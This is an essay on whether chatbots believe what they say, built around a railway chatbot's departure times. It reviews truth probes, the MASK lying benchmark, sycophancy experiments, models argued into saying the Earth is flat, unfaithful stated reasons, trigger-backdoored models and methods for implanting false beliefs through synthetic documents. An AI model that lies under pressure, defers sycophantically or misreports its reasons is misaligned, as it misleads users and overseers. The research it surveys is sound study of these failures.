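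A chatbot that answers travellers directly is a harder case, because nobody reads the answers before they go out. The railway might adopt them in advance by promising to stand behind whatever its chatbot tells people about its trains. It would then have a commitment and a reputation to lose, so Kauffeld's basis would apply to the railway. But perhaps no one there has any belief about the particular sentence the traveller received. The railway can sincerely believe that its system usually gets train times right without believing that this train leaves at 23:40. So the traveller could presume that the railway had taken care over the system, but not that the answer was sincere.

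Even this presumption is weaker for a general-purpose chatbot. Its developer may know nothing about the railway, and often warns users that answers may contain mistakes. In Grice's terms, the warning comes close to opting out. A developer that tells users to check important information has declined to vouch for the time of the last train, however confidently the chatbot states it.

Löhr (2025), in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, argues that treating chatbots as proxies doesn't solve the problem. The responsibility that comes with a speech act is interpersonal and directed, meaning that one party owes it to another. Löhr thinks it seems to belong to the chatbot itself, if it belongs anywhere. We can then either conclude that chatbots don't really speak or broaden our idea of responsibility to include them.

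Löhr's objection is strongest when the company has never addressed the user about the matter. It seems weaker in the railway's case, because the railway has promised travellers that it will stand behind its chatbot. Travellers may not care who spoke, as long as they know whom to complain to.

Another possibility is to rely less on anyone's word. *No Certificate, No Categorical Speech Act* (2026) proposes that a machine speaking publicly should need a certificate before it can state something flatly. For a train time, a dated link to the railway's own data might serve as the certificate. The traveller could then check the time of the 23:40 himself, and it would matter much less whether the chatbot, or anyone at the company that made it, believed that the time was right.

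## Looking inside models for beliefs

A chatbot's answer of "23:40" can match or contradict a belief only if the chatbot has one. Some philosophers would look for that belief in the model's internal states, and others in how the model behaves across many situations. Computer scientists have trained tools that use the numbers a model computes while processing a statement to predict whether the statement is true. The predictions are often accurate, but they don't by themselves show that the model believes anything.

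### Four criteria for an internal belief

Economists can find out what a person believes by offering bets. A clerk who would rather win a pound if the last train leaves at 23:40 than if it leaves at 23:10 thinks 23:40 is more likely. As Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) point out in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, this doesn't work with a language model, which can't receive the money and may not want it. But researchers can see and change any number a model computes. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore propose looking inside the model for a mechanism that marks sentences as true or false and helps determine what the model writes.

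Herrmann and Levinstein don't think that training a model to predict text rules out its having beliefs. Evolution selected people for leaving descendants, yet people track the truth about many things because it helps them. They set four criteria for calling an internal state belief-like: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A state can meet each criterion to a greater or lesser degree.

Accuracy means the state mostly marks true statements as true on subjects where the model should know the answer. If the model has seen the railway's timetable many times in training, the state should mark "The last train leaves at 23:40" as true and "The last train leaves at 23:10" as false. Researchers have to test this on settled facts, where truth tends to coincide with other properties, such as being widely believed. The correct time may also be the one most people would give, so an accurate state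 might be marking popular opinion.

Coherence means that the state treats related statements consistently. If it marks "The last train leaves at 23:40" as true, it should mark "The last train does not leave at 23:40" as false and "No train leaves after 23:40" as true. It should also be consistent for combinations, such as "The last train leaves at 23:40 and Paris is in France." Researchers can test coherence without knowing when the train leaves. But a state that marked what most people in the West believe could be nearly as coherent as one that marked the truth.

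Uniformity means that researchers can read the state in the same way whatever the subject. A state that they could read this way for railways but not for cities or arithmetic would meet the criterion poorly. Herrmann and Levinstein include it partly for practical reasons, since researchers can't use a method that works only where they have already checked the answers to find out what a model believes about anything else. They accept that a model might track the truth in different ways for different subjects. It would then have beliefs in some sense, but no single kind of state would contain them all.

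Use means that the model relies on the state to produce its output. If researchers alter the state so that it marks 23:40 as false, the chatbot should give a different time, or at least stop booking taxis to meet the 23:40. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine a chatbot that recommends taking an umbrella in the rain. If researchers push its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood and it then recommends a newspaper instead, it was probably using that representation.

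A chatbot could have a state that met all four criteria and still be insincere. A chatbot that aimed to make the traveller miss his train would also need to represent the departure time correctly. Researchers would still have to compare what the model represents as true with what it told him. The criteria apply to a model at one moment, and Herrmann and Levinstein leave open whether a belief must also be stable over time.

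### Belief as a pattern of behaviour

In *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"*, Schwitzgebel argues that belief doesn't depend on any particular internal mechanism, a view he calls superficialism. Like other dispositionalists, he identifies a belief with a pattern of tendencies, and he compares beliefs to personality traits. An extravert's brain explains why she is outgoing, but she would be just as much an extravert if a very different brain produced the same behaviour and feelings.

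Schwitzgebel thinks belief includes a disposition to have certain conscious experiences. Someone who believes the last train leaves at 23:40, for example, would feel surprised to find the platform dark before then. Since nobody knows how to establish whether a machine has such experiences, he introduces "belief*", which is belief without the conscious part. To have this belief* about the train, a chatbot would have to give that time consistently, use it in other answers that depend on it, and rarely deny it or claim not to know. It would also have to draw obvious conclusions, such as that someone who reaches the station at midnight will need a taxi. These dispositions would have to be fairly stable unless new evidence came in.

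He judged that the chatbots of early 2025 generally fell short of this. That March he asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table. It answered iron, listed the elements in order, and concluded that the answer was cobalt. He found models stable enough on common knowledge, such as Paris being the capital of France, that they probably did have beliefs* about it. He expected the boundary to move as the technology improved.

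Superficialism allows for insincerity because a belief shows up in many kinds of behaviour, and one statement can conflict with the rest. If a chatbot tells the traveller 23:10 but books his taxi to meet the 23:40, and gives everyone else 23:40 too, there is a good case that it has told him something it doesn't believe*. This test doesn't require access to the model's internal activity. A model could pass it and still fail Herrmann and Levinstein's uniformity criterion, if different mechanisms produced its consistent behaviour on different subjects.

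### Belief read off from answers

Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, ask whether a model's internal states are the right kind of thing to be beliefs. A false belief is defective because it is false, whereas imagining something false, such as being head chef at a French restaurant, isn't a mistake. In a model that has only been pre-trained, internal states serve to predict text, so a false state that predicts text well isn't defective. Hofweber and colleagues conclude that such models don't generally have beliefs. Post-training that rewards truthfulness may turn the same states into beliefs by giving them a new purpose.

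They then propose a way to measure how strongly a model believes something. Researchers ask "Is it the case that the last train leaves at 23:40?" and add up the probabilities the model gives to all the ways of saying yes, and to all the ways of saying no. The strength of the belief, or credence, is:

credence = P(yes) ÷ (P(yes) + P(no))

Suppose the model gives a probability of 0.56 to "yes", "indeed" and similar replies, 0.14 to "no" and its equivalents, and the remaining 0.30 to replies such as "Please check the railway's website." Its credence in 23:40 is then 0.56 ÷ (0.56 + 0.14), or 0.8. Hofweber and colleagues don't count replies like "I am quite sure that it does", so that they can ask separately whether a model's stated confidence matches its credence.

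They call what this measures "revealed belief" and acknowledge that the method would not work for a model that had learned to lie. Suppose the railway trains its chatbot to tell everyone that the last train leaves at 23:10, so that the station empties early. The chatbot will almost always say no when asked about 23:40, so the formula will assign it the belief that the train doesn't leave then. To call the chatbot a liar, researchers would need evidence of its belief other than the answer itself. Hofweber and colleagues doubt that anyone can find such evidence.

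### How a truth probe works

A truth probe is an attempt to find it. The method resembles experiments in which neuroscientists try to work out from a brain scan what someone is looking at. As *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) explains, each point in a typical scan averages the activity of hundreds of thousands of neurons. Researchers who study a language model can record every number exactly. They usually proceed as follows:

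1. They write statements that they know to be true or false, such as "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Paris is in Japan."
2. They run each statement through the model and record its activations, the numbers it computes on the way to predicting the next word. Models compute these in successive layers. Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small model made by Meta, has 32 layers, each of which produces 4,096 numbers for every piece of text. Researchers often take the numbers at the final full stop, because by then the model has been able to gather information from the whole sentence.
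3. They train a linear classifier on these numbers. It multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results, and converts the total into a probability that the statement is true. Training adjusts the weights until the true statements score high and the false ones low.
4. They test the classifier on statements it has not seen, preferably about a different subject.

The probe computes the probability that a statement is true as σ(w · (h − μ)), where h is the list of activations, μ is their average over the training statements, w is the list of weights, and σ is a function that converts any number into one between 0 and 1. The weights define a "truth direction". The further a statement's activations lie in that direction, the higher the probability the probe assigns.

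The classifier can be very simple and still do well. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) compared four kinds of probe and found that two linear ones were more accurate than a small neural network. *Understanding Large Language Models* reports that a probe by Bürger and colleagues classified simple true and false statements with 94 per cent accuracy, using activations from layer 12 of Llama-3-8B. This means the model had computed something closely related to truth well before it produced a word.

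### The first probes and their critics

Collin Burns and colleagues published one of the first truth probes in 2022, in "Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision". They looked for a pattern in the activations that behaved coherently, for example by giving a statement and its negation opposite values, and did not tell the probe which statements were true. In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained a probe on labelled statements, so they relied on how accurately it predicted the labels.

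Levinstein and Herrmann criticised both methods in "Still No Lie Detector for Language Models". Azaria and Mitchell's statements included "Penguins can fly" but no negations such as "Penguins cannot fly". When Levinstein and Herrmann added negations to a set of common facts, the probes' accuracy fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent, about what guessing would achieve. Training the probes on some other negated sentences first did not solve the problem. So the probes had detected something that coincided with truth in the original statements, rather than truth itself. The models might still represent truth in a way that the probes missed.

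Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark also reported in 2023 that truth directions carried over from one subject to another. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) rechecked this with a classifier that was given only the wording, not the activations. After training on comparisons of numbers ("larger than" and "smaller than"), it scored 0.49 on Spanish–English translations, where guessing would give 0.5. Marks and Tegmark's probes scored 0.97 with models of both 13 billion and 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), so the wording can't explain their success.

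The probes transferred much less well between the two kinds of comparison. A probe trained only on "larger than" and tested on "smaller than" was nearly always wrong with the smaller model, scoring 0.07, and scored 0.55 with the larger one. The translation result is good evidence of uniformity across two very different subjects, but the model may still represent closely related sentences in ways that a single probe can't detect.

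### Negation, counting and unfamiliar wording

Some of these failures depend on where in the model researchers look. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained a separate probe at each layer of four Llama and Gemma models. They measured each probe by the chance that it gives a random true statement a higher score than a random false one, so 1 is perfect, 0.5 is guessing and 0 is exactly backwards.

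In Llama-3.1-8B, probes trained on sentences like "The city of Paris is in France" were almost perfect from layer 4. But in layers 4 to 10, the same probes scored about 0 on sentences like "The city of Paris is not in Australia", systematically classifying the true ones as false. In the middle layers, they handled both kinds well. The early layers seem to register whether Paris is associated with Australia, while the "not" seems to be processed only later. These results are encouraging for coherence, and they show that a probe can fail because it reads too early a layer.

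Truth was harder to detect in statements that take several steps to check. Poulis and colleagues tested sums with up to three operations and statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five names. Probes could detect truth only in later layers, and probes trained on simple facts transferred much less well. So a probe that works for "The last train leaves at 23:40" might not work for "Exactly two trains leave after 23:00." Instructing the model to assess whether a statement was correct changed the truth direction and could improve transfer between factual tasks, so a probe may pick up a judgement that the model makes partly because someone asked for one.

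Changes in style seem to matter less. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) found that probes performed worse on negated statements and on a different collection of medical questions, but that a change of register, such as from formal to everyday language, left the truth direction largely intact. This supports the view that models represent truth uniformly across styles, though not across sources.

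When a probe fails on new statements, it can be unclear whether the model doesn't represent their truth or the probe is using the wrong direction. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) distinguishes these possibilities by both training and testing new probes on the unfamiliar statements. If even these probes do badly, the model's representation has probably become less clear. The paper concludes that representations of truthfulness rely on a superficial resemblance to familiar text. If so, a model might represent the time of the last train clearly when the sentence resembles a timetable, and much less clearly when a passenger words it oddly. A better probe of the same kind would not fix this failure of accuracy and coherence.

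### Truth and telling people what they want to hear

A probe meant to catch a chatbot saying what it doesn't believe has to work on insincere statements as well as false ones. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B with five kinds of truth: definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical. The fictional statements included "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor." A probe trained on any one kind worked well on the others, which is stronger evidence that the model represents truth uniformly than success on cities and translations alone. But a state that marks Frodo's journey as true can't simply mark what the model takes to have happened in the real world.

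Ying and colleagues then tested sycophancy, a model's tendency to say what the user seems to want or already thinks. They asked the model science and mathematics questions, and repeated them with a user who claimed relevant expertise and favoured a particular answer. They counted the model as lying if it dropped its original answer for the user's. Probes trained on the five kinds of truth scored about 0.55 at detecting this, barely better than guessing. A probe trained on every kind of example together, including sycophantic ones, did well on all of them.

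Ying and colleagues infer that models contain some truth directions that work for nearly everything and others that work for a single subject. They also found that post-training seems to separate sycophancy from ordinary falsehood. Probes trained on factual and other non-ethical truths scored 0.74 on sycophancy in the pre-trained versions of two Llama models, but 0.62 and 0.59 in the chat versions.

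These cases may not all be lies. A clerk who says "23:10" and then defers to a colleague who claims to have written the timetable may have changed his mind. A model could likewise change its mind when a user says he has a PhD in mathematics. A probe trained to detect the switch may be detecting deference rather than a conflict between the model's words and its belief. The experiment shows that a general truth probe detects this behaviour poorly, but showing insincerity would also require evidence that the model still represented its first answer as true.

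### Long conversations

A probe's reading for the same statement can change during a conversation. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) reports that a model may represent information as factual at the beginning and as non-factual by the end, or the other way round. These changes mostly affect information relevant to the conversation, while general knowledge stays much the same. If someone spends an hour writing a story with a chatbot in which the last train leaves at 23:55, a probe's reading for a statement about that departure time might change, but its reading for a statement about the capital of France probably would not.

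The model may have changed its belief, it may be tracking what is true in the story, or the direction the probe reads may no longer represent truth. The study found that pushing the activations along a given direction could have very different effects at different points in a conversation, so researchers can't assume that the direction keeps its meaning. This is a problem for uniformity and for the ordinary expectation that beliefs last. It doesn't show that models lack beliefs, because people also change their minds during conversations and talk about fiction.

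*Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2025) tests stability without a conversation. Researchers train one probe to separate true statements from all others, then train another after changing which statements count as "true", for example by adding some that are neither true nor false. They then count how many statements the first probe classifies as true and the second does not. Judgements tend to be more stable on familiar matters. Because relabelling the examples changes only the probe, the test measures how clearly the model separates truths from other statements, which bears on accuracy. It does not measure whether the model would keep a belief when challenged.

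### Planting a false belief

Researchers can test a measure of belief by first trying to give a model a belief it didn't have. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tried to implant 24 false facts in Llama-3.3-70B, ranging from plausible recent news to an inverse cube law of gravity. One example was that people usually bake cakes at 450°F (the usual temperature is 350°F).

They compared three methods. One gave the model a persuasive prompt stating the false fact. Another edited the parts of the model that seemed to hold the original fact. The third trained the model further on 40,000 invented documents, including news articles and textbooks, that took the false fact for granted, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages. They then checked whether the model used the false fact in other tasks, whether it stood by the fact under scrutiny, and how it represented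 the fact.

Direct editing worked poorly. Prompting and document training both produced models that applied the false fact in tasks that didn't mention it, such as writing code for a smart oven. Using the fact in this way is behavioural evidence of the kind Schwitzgebel would look for. When challenged, prompted models often gave up the false fact, while models trained on documents usually kept it unless it was plainly absurd. They were still not fully consistent. The model with the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems but could recognise it as false when asked to find the error in a passage.

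Both prompting and document training made ordinary truth probes classify most of the false facts as true and the facts they replaced as false. So a probe can give the same result for a claim the model will drop under questioning and one it will defend. If the railway's instructions to its chatbot say that the last train leaves at 23:10, a probe may mark 23:10 as true because the model has read it there, even though the model would go back to saying 23:40 when questioned.

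Slocum and colleagues also ran a stricter test, in which they implanted 20 false facts and 20 true ones in the smaller Llama-3.1-8B and added 20 subjects about which they had implanted nothing. They trained probes to separate truth from falsehood on 59 of these 60 subjects and tested them on the remaining one. The probes identified most of the implanted falsehoods, but missed all the false news dated after the model's original training ended and three of the five false events from before it. The model represented these plausible falsehoods so much like truths that probes trained this way could not tell them apart.

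When a probe detected a false fact, the model may still have believed it. The invented documents used more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do, and Slocum and colleagues think the probe may have relied on this difference. They also implanted true facts to guard against this, but could not rule it out. The experiment is therefore better evidence that training can create belief-like states than that a probe can reliably tell genuine beliefs from planted ones.

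*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) tried to combine the two successful methods. It trained a model on documents that followed from facts listed in its prompt, so that it would learn to assume new facts placed in the prompt were true. This worked better than ordinary prompting, but the model still backed down when challenged over several turns. A model seems able to adopt a claim more or less deeply, and a single reading of its activations may not show how deeply.

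### Whether the signal drives the answer

A probe may detect whether a statement is true from activations that have little effect on the model's output. To test whether the model uses these activations, researchers have to change them and see whether the output changes.

In 2023, Marks and Tegmark asked a model whether a statement such as "Paris is in France" was true or false, and altered the activations that seemed to mark it as true. This could change the model's answer, which is evidence that the model was using those activations. But a chatbot asked for a train time has to produce a statement rather than judge one, and it might do so without using the same activations.

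Ying and colleagues tried a task closer to the traveller's, with 1,024 factual questions and the small Llama-3.1-8B. For each question they measured the ratio of the probability of the correct answer to that of a wrong answer of the same type, such as another person's name. Pushing the activations along truth directions specific to one subject typically raised this ratio by about 5 per cent, while pushing them along the most general truth direction lowered it by about 7 per cent. The effects were largest where the model already gave the correct answer the higher probability, so the push mostly reinforced correct answers and rarely corrected mistakes.

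The most general direction best meets the criterion of uniformity, but in this experiment it did not steer the model towards the truth. Ying and colleagues suggest that it may be a mixture of narrower directions, only some of which affect the output. The direction also reflected sycophancy, which may have made it a poor guide to factual questions. Either way, a probe could correctly detect that the model's activations represent 23:40 as true while something else, such as the user's apparent wish for an earlier train, determines the time the chatbot gives him.

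## Testing whether models say what they otherwise treat as true

Researchers can test whether a model says what it otherwise treats as true without access to its activations. They ask the model a plain question, ask it again in a situation where a false answer would be convenient, and compare the replies. Suppose a chatbot answers 23:40 when travellers simply ask when the last train leaves. The railway then instructs it to help empty the station early, and it tells the next traveller 23:10. The chatbot can give the right time, so ignorance doesn't explain the wrong one.

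### What a comparison of answers can show

If the last train does leave at 23:40, there are four possible results.

| Plain answer | Answer under pressure | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 23:40 | 23:40 | Honest and right |
| 23:10 | 23:10 | An honest mistake |
| 23:40 | 23:10 | A lie |
| 23:10 | 23:40 | Insincere, but true by accident |

A test that checked only the replies given under pressure would not distinguish the honest mistake from the lie, because the traveller reads "23:10" in both cases. It would also give full marks to the accidentally true reply.

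These verdicts assume that the model believes its plain answer, so a chatbot trained to say 23:10 to everyone would pass as honestly mistaken.

The model may also give a different answer under pressure without lying. If the railway's message says that the timetable changed this evening, the chatbot may have revised what it treats as true. If the user is writing a play, the chatbot may be supplying a line for a character. A different answer wouldn't show insincerity in either case, so the wording of both questions matters a good deal.

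### The MASK benchmark

Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) used this design to test 30 models in *The MASK Benchmark*. They wrote 1,500 examples, each about a fact that anyone can check, such as the US poverty rate in 2020 (11.4 per cent). One prompt gives the model a reason to misstate the fact. The researchers also ask about the fact neutrally three times, and add two indirect questions if the answer is yes or no. They treat the neutral answer as the model's belief if it is consistent, and otherwise record that the model has no belief. This is weaker than the definition of belief as a state that guides both speech and action, since the test covers only what the model says.

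A second language model reads every reply and extracts the claim in it, counting a reply that only reports what "some people say" as making no claim. When researchers did this by hand for 150 examples, their final verdicts matched the automatic ones 86.4 per cent of the time, so small differences between models mean little.

*Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) lists the benchmark's six kinds of pressure. Some prompts create a situation in which a well-known fact is inconvenient. Others ask the model to invent a statistic, continue a draft that contains falsehoods, or produce disinformation. A fifth kind tests whether the model will stand by a falsehood it has already told. In the sixth, the operator privately gives the model a fact and encourages it to tell the user something else. The researchers ask no neutral questions for this last kind because the fact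 is already in the prompt, so they compare the model's statement with what it has just read rather than with what it learned in training.

Among ten models available in early 2025, Grok 2 lied most often, in 63.0 per cent of examples, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet least often, in 26.6 per cent. GPT-4o lied in 44.5 per cent. The more capable models answered correctly more than 70 per cent of the time when asked neutrally. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing tended to be more accurate about facts (a correlation of 0.87) but less honest about them under pressure (−0.60).

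In an online summary of *The MASK Benchmark*, the researchers report that telling models to always be honest improved their honesty by about 12 per cent, and that altering the models' activations improved it by about 14 per cent in some cases. The models could therefore have answered more honestly, and a one-sentence instruction was sometimes enough to make them do so.

I think "lie" is too strong a word for some of these results. According to Scale Labs, part of the company that helped build the benchmark, 15 to 25 per cent of the prompts in most categories ask directly for a falsehood, as do about half of the disinformation prompts. If a chatbot drafts a notice with the wrong departure time because a station manager asked it to, the notice will deceive travellers, but the chatbot hasn't misled the manager, who knows what she asked for. Its behaviour may be harmful without being an insincere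 assertion to its user. Ren and colleagues define lying as requiring an intent to deceive, but they build that intent into the situations they describe and don't check for it in each reply.

The prompts are also deliberately difficult. Scale Labs says people wrote them adversarially against particular models, including GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The lie rates therefore can't be used to estimate how often a traveller with an ordinary question will get an insincere answer, though they do show that the models would often contradict their own neutral answers when the situation favoured it.

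Later results are harder to interpret. *Smarter models lie less*, a forum post, gives a non-lying rate of 95 per cent for Claude 4 Sonnet Thinking, but criticises this score for counting evasive and inconsistent answers as honest. A model that evaded every question would get a perfect score. The objection matters because such answers can be common. In the original results, no model gave plainly honest answers to more than 46 per cent of the examples. Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied in 26.6 per cent, so it must have evaded the question, refused, or shown no consistent belief in at least 27 per cent.

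The MASK benchmark also leaves out deception by omission. If a chatbot correctly gives the train's time as 23:40 but conceals that the train doesn't stop at the traveller's station, MASK would not count that as a lie.

### Arguing a model out of what it said

A user can also put pressure on a chatbot by arguing with it, without giving it any reason to deceive a third party. In *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026) tried to make models give up five claims that many other beliefs depend on: that the Earth is round, that people landed on the Moon, that evolution happened, that Madrid is the capital of Spain, and that 2 + 2 = 4. The claim about Madrid was the least central, since less would have to change if it were false.

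They first presented the false opposite of each claim, and the models rejected it, often in strong language. To pressure a model into changing its answer, they told it in some turns that friends should share beliefs and asked it to trust them. In others they argued that it only repeated its training data and couldn't check its own reasoning, so it had no right to reject any particular claim. If it resisted, they used its earlier concessions against it or criticised its habits of argument. They offered no new evidence about the Moon landings or the shape of the Earth.

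All eight models in the first group, available in October 2025, gave in, usually after three to eight turns. When the user asked DeepSeek Reasoner to "be vulnerable" and take a risk with them, it replied that it had nothing left to hide behind and that the Earth was flat. GPT-4o went on to explain what horizons and nightfall would be like on a flat Earth. In February 2026, Sokol and colleagues repeated the experiment with eight newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. Some of these resisted appeals to friendship but gave in when the argument turned to their lack of independent knowledge or to the way they were arguing.

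Sokol and colleagues counted a model as having given way if it endorsed the false claim or suspended judgement about the true one, even if it did either in only one of five conversations. Saying that one can't be certain about the Moon landings is a much smaller step than saying that they were faked. The experiment therefore shows that such failures are possible, but not how common they are.

Sokol and colleagues conclude that these claims did not work as core beliefs in the models under these conditions, not that the models lack beliefs. They did not test people in the same conversations, so the comparison with human stubbornness relies on other research. A philosophy student may admit that she can't refute an argument for scepticism and still know where Spain's government is. Sokol and colleagues point out that no model responded this way when it capitulated, but that follows largely from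 how they define capitulation.

The results leave it unclear whether the models were insincere. A model that says the Earth is flat may now treat that as true, may be playing along, or may be saying what the user wants while still representing the Earth as round. The researchers told models not to treat the claim as hypothetical and excluded answers that openly did, but they acknowledge that a model could pretend without saying so. Even so, someone who has spent an hour pressing a chatbot to agree with him should give its agreement little weight, because his insistence would explain it whether or not the chatbot believes what it says.

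This is an extreme test of sycophancy, which researchers more often study with ordinary opinions and questions. Sharma and colleagues reported in 2023 that models trained on human ratings tended to agree with a user's stated position whether or not it was true, probably because raters preferred agreeable answers. According to Sokol and colleagues, OpenAI has since reported training GPT-5 to be less sycophantic, and Anthropic used artificial conversations to train Claude Opus 4.7 to withstand users' objections. Such training may explain why the newer models resisted appeals to friendship, but the experiment can't establish the cause and didn't include Opus 4.7.

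### Defending an answer and believing it

Researchers can also have a model assess the answer it has just given, instead of asking the question again under different conditions. In *Confidently Deceptive*, Asad, Obadinma and colleagues (2026) asked models to rate each answer on "belief", or how likely it was to be correct, and "commitment", or how firmly the model could defend it if challenged, whether or not it was true. They converted both ratings to a scale from 0 to 1 and subtracted belief from commitment.

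The main experiments used three open-weight models, Qwen3-32B, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4.7-Flash. Some prompts told the model to give a false answer. Others, including 334 examples from MASK, only put it in a situation that might lead it to deceive someone. Another model read the written reasoning and the answer, and judged whether the reply was deceptive. On the MASK examples, with a neutral instruction, it classed 27 per cent of Qwen's replies as deceptive, 22 per cent of GLM's and 8 per cent of GPT-OSS's. These figures aren't comparable with Ren and colleagues' lie rates, because they come from a different method and only some of the MASK examples.

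When nobody asked for a falsehood, Qwen and GLM on average reported more commitment than belief for their deceptive answers, and slightly less commitment than belief for their other answers. The gap in deceptive answers ranged from 0.03 to 0.31, depending on the model, the prompt and the set of examples. It was much larger when the researchers asked for falsehoods. In one set of scenarios, when they told Qwen to give a false answer that seemed honest, it reported an average commitment of 0.44 and a belief of 0.07. When they also told it to report the highest confidence it could justify, its commitment rose to 0.85 and its belief fell to 0.05.

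To check whether the instructions had caused the low belief ratings, Asad and colleagues showed each model its answer again in a new conversation, with the original question but without the instructions or the earlier ratings. When nobody had asked for a falsehood, Qwen and GLM gave their deceptive answers average belief ratings between 0.16 and 0.56, compared with 0.77 to 0.81 for their other answers. The models' statements under pressure often conflicted with their neutral judgements.

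A gap between the ratings is not in itself a sign of insincerity. A barrister could sincerely say both that she was well able to defend her client's alibi and that she thought it probably false. The question about commitment concerns how well an answer would stand up in an argument, not whether the model takes responsibility for it, as a speaker does when vouching for something in Kauffeld's sense. The low belief rating is more revealing, because the model has presented an answer as true and then rated it as unlikely.

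Asad and colleagues warn that these self-reports do not directly establish what a model believes, or whether it would maintain its answer when challenged. For example, they tested models that other researchers had trained to answer yes-or-no questions falsely whenever the prompt contained an irrelevant trigger, such as a woman's name. Versions of Gemma and Qwen with this trigger gave their false answers average belief ratings of 0.84 and 0.87. Asad and colleagues say that these models behave as though they believe the falsehoods. That would be a very odd belief, since it would appear when the prompt contains a woman's name and disappear when the name is removed. The training may instead have changed the model's reports about its answers along with the answers, and we can't tell from the ratings alone which explanation is right.

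Low belief ratings still helped to pick out deceptive replies. When one deceptive and one non-deceptive reply were chosen at random, Qwen's rating was lower for the deceptive one about 88 per cent of the time on one set of scenarios and 86 per cent on the MASK examples. GLM's figures were 72 and 83 per cent. If a traveller asked a chatbot how likely its answer was to be correct, a low figure would be a good reason to check the time it gave. A high figure would reassure him much less, because a system that has learned to give a false time may also have learned to rate it highly.

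### Whether stated reasons match choices

If a chatbot recommends the 23:10 train and says that reliability mattered most, it makes a claim about its own choice as well as about the trains. Freedman and Toni (2026) tested such claims in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*. They gave models pairs of options, such as two drugs rated low, medium or high on efficacy, adherence, safety and durability. Neither drug was better in every respect. The model had to choose one and name the attribute that mattered most.

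Freedman and Toni then worked out from the choices how much weight each attribute carried. They coded low, medium and high as −1, 0 and 1, and fitted this formula separately for each model and theme:

log-odds of choosing A = *b*₀ + Σ *b* × (A's level − B's level)

The sum runs over the four attributes, and each *b* is an attribute's weight. Suppose, with invented numbers, that *b*₀ is 0 and the weights are 1.5 for efficacy, 1.0 for safety and 0.5 for adherence. Drug A is one level better on efficacy, one level worse on safety and two levels better on adherence, and the drugs are equally durable. The contributions of 1.5, −1.0 and 1.0 add up to 1.5. The formula gives an 82 per cent chance that the model will choose A, with efficacy as the main reason. If the model picks A but names adherence as its main reason, its stated reason doesn't match the one from the formula.

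The researchers tested GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano, Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-14B, each with and without extended reasoning, on choices about drugs, public policy and software. The formula predicted 80.4 per cent of choices in new problems, so the models were not choosing at random. But the reason a model gave matched the one inferred from its behaviour only 61.0 per cent of the time.

Some of the mismatches came from close calls. If efficacy and safety contribute almost equally, it is hard to say that either was the real reason. In a related analysis, the stated and inferred reasons differed in 42 per cent of the closest quarter of cases and 11 per cent of the clearest quarter. Freedman and Toni also took 314 cases in which the two reasons differed and removed one attribute at a time. Removing the attribute the model had named changed its choice in 36.0 per cent of them, so the stated reason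 sometimes affected the choice, but removing the attribute inferred from its behaviour changed the choice in 59.2 per cent.

This is evidence that models give unreliable accounts of their own choices, but weaker evidence that they are insincere, because a speaker can be honestly wrong about himself. Michael, who wrongly believes that he likes cherries, would give a sincere but false explanation of why he bought some. A model might likewise take safety to be the reason for its choice when the reason was efficacy. Freedman and Toni favour this kind of reading, in which models have "limited verbal access" to what drives their decisions. They claim to have found only a weak kind of belief, and only in simple, artificial choices. So a chatbot's explanation of why it recommended a train deserves less trust than the departure time it gives, which the traveller can check.

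### Indifference to truth and overstatement

A model can also disregard what it believes without systematically contradicting it. Liang and colleagues proposed a measure of this in "Machine Bullshit" (2025), starting from Frankfurt's idea of speech produced without regard to truth. They estimate a model's belief from the probabilities it gives to possible answers, and compare this with what it claims outright. Their index is:

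bullshit index = 1 − |correlation between belief and claim|

A chatbot whose yes-or-no answers always match its beliefs scores 0 on the index. So does one whose answers always contradict its beliefs, because a consistent liar also has to keep track of the truth. A chatbot whose answers are unrelated to its beliefs scores 1. The index therefore separates indifference to the truth from both honesty and lying, but telling honesty from lying also requires the sign of the correlation between beliefs and answers.

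Liang and colleagues found that training on human approval raised the index. This gives some support to Hicks, Humphries and Slater, who argued that such systems aim to satisfy people rather than to say what is true. But a score between 0 and 1 means that a model's beliefs still affect its claims somewhat, so indifference comes in degrees. The index also depends on treating certain probabilities as beliefs, much as MASK depends on treating the neutral answer as one. Liang and colleagues also counted separately empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and "paltering", which means using true statements to mislead.

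Style can overstate a claim even if the claim is true. In *Saying More Than They Know*, Bakhshi (2026) compared 225 argumentative texts: 75 by human experts, 75 by other people, and 75 by GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The human texts all dated from before November 2022, when few people could have used a chatbot to write them. He distinguished uncertainty tied to evidence, as in "some studies suggest", from "performed hesitancy", which includes remarks about a subject's complexity that don't help the reader identify which claims are doubtful.

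| | Experts | Other people | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performed hesitancy, per sentence | 0.057 | 0.058 | 0.114 |
| Genuine markers of uncertainty, per sentence | 0.283 | 0.182 | 0.242 |
| Runs of three parallel phrases, per text | 3.73 | 4.87 | 7.13 |
| Rhetorical questions, per text | 5.55 | 5.11 | 2.28 |

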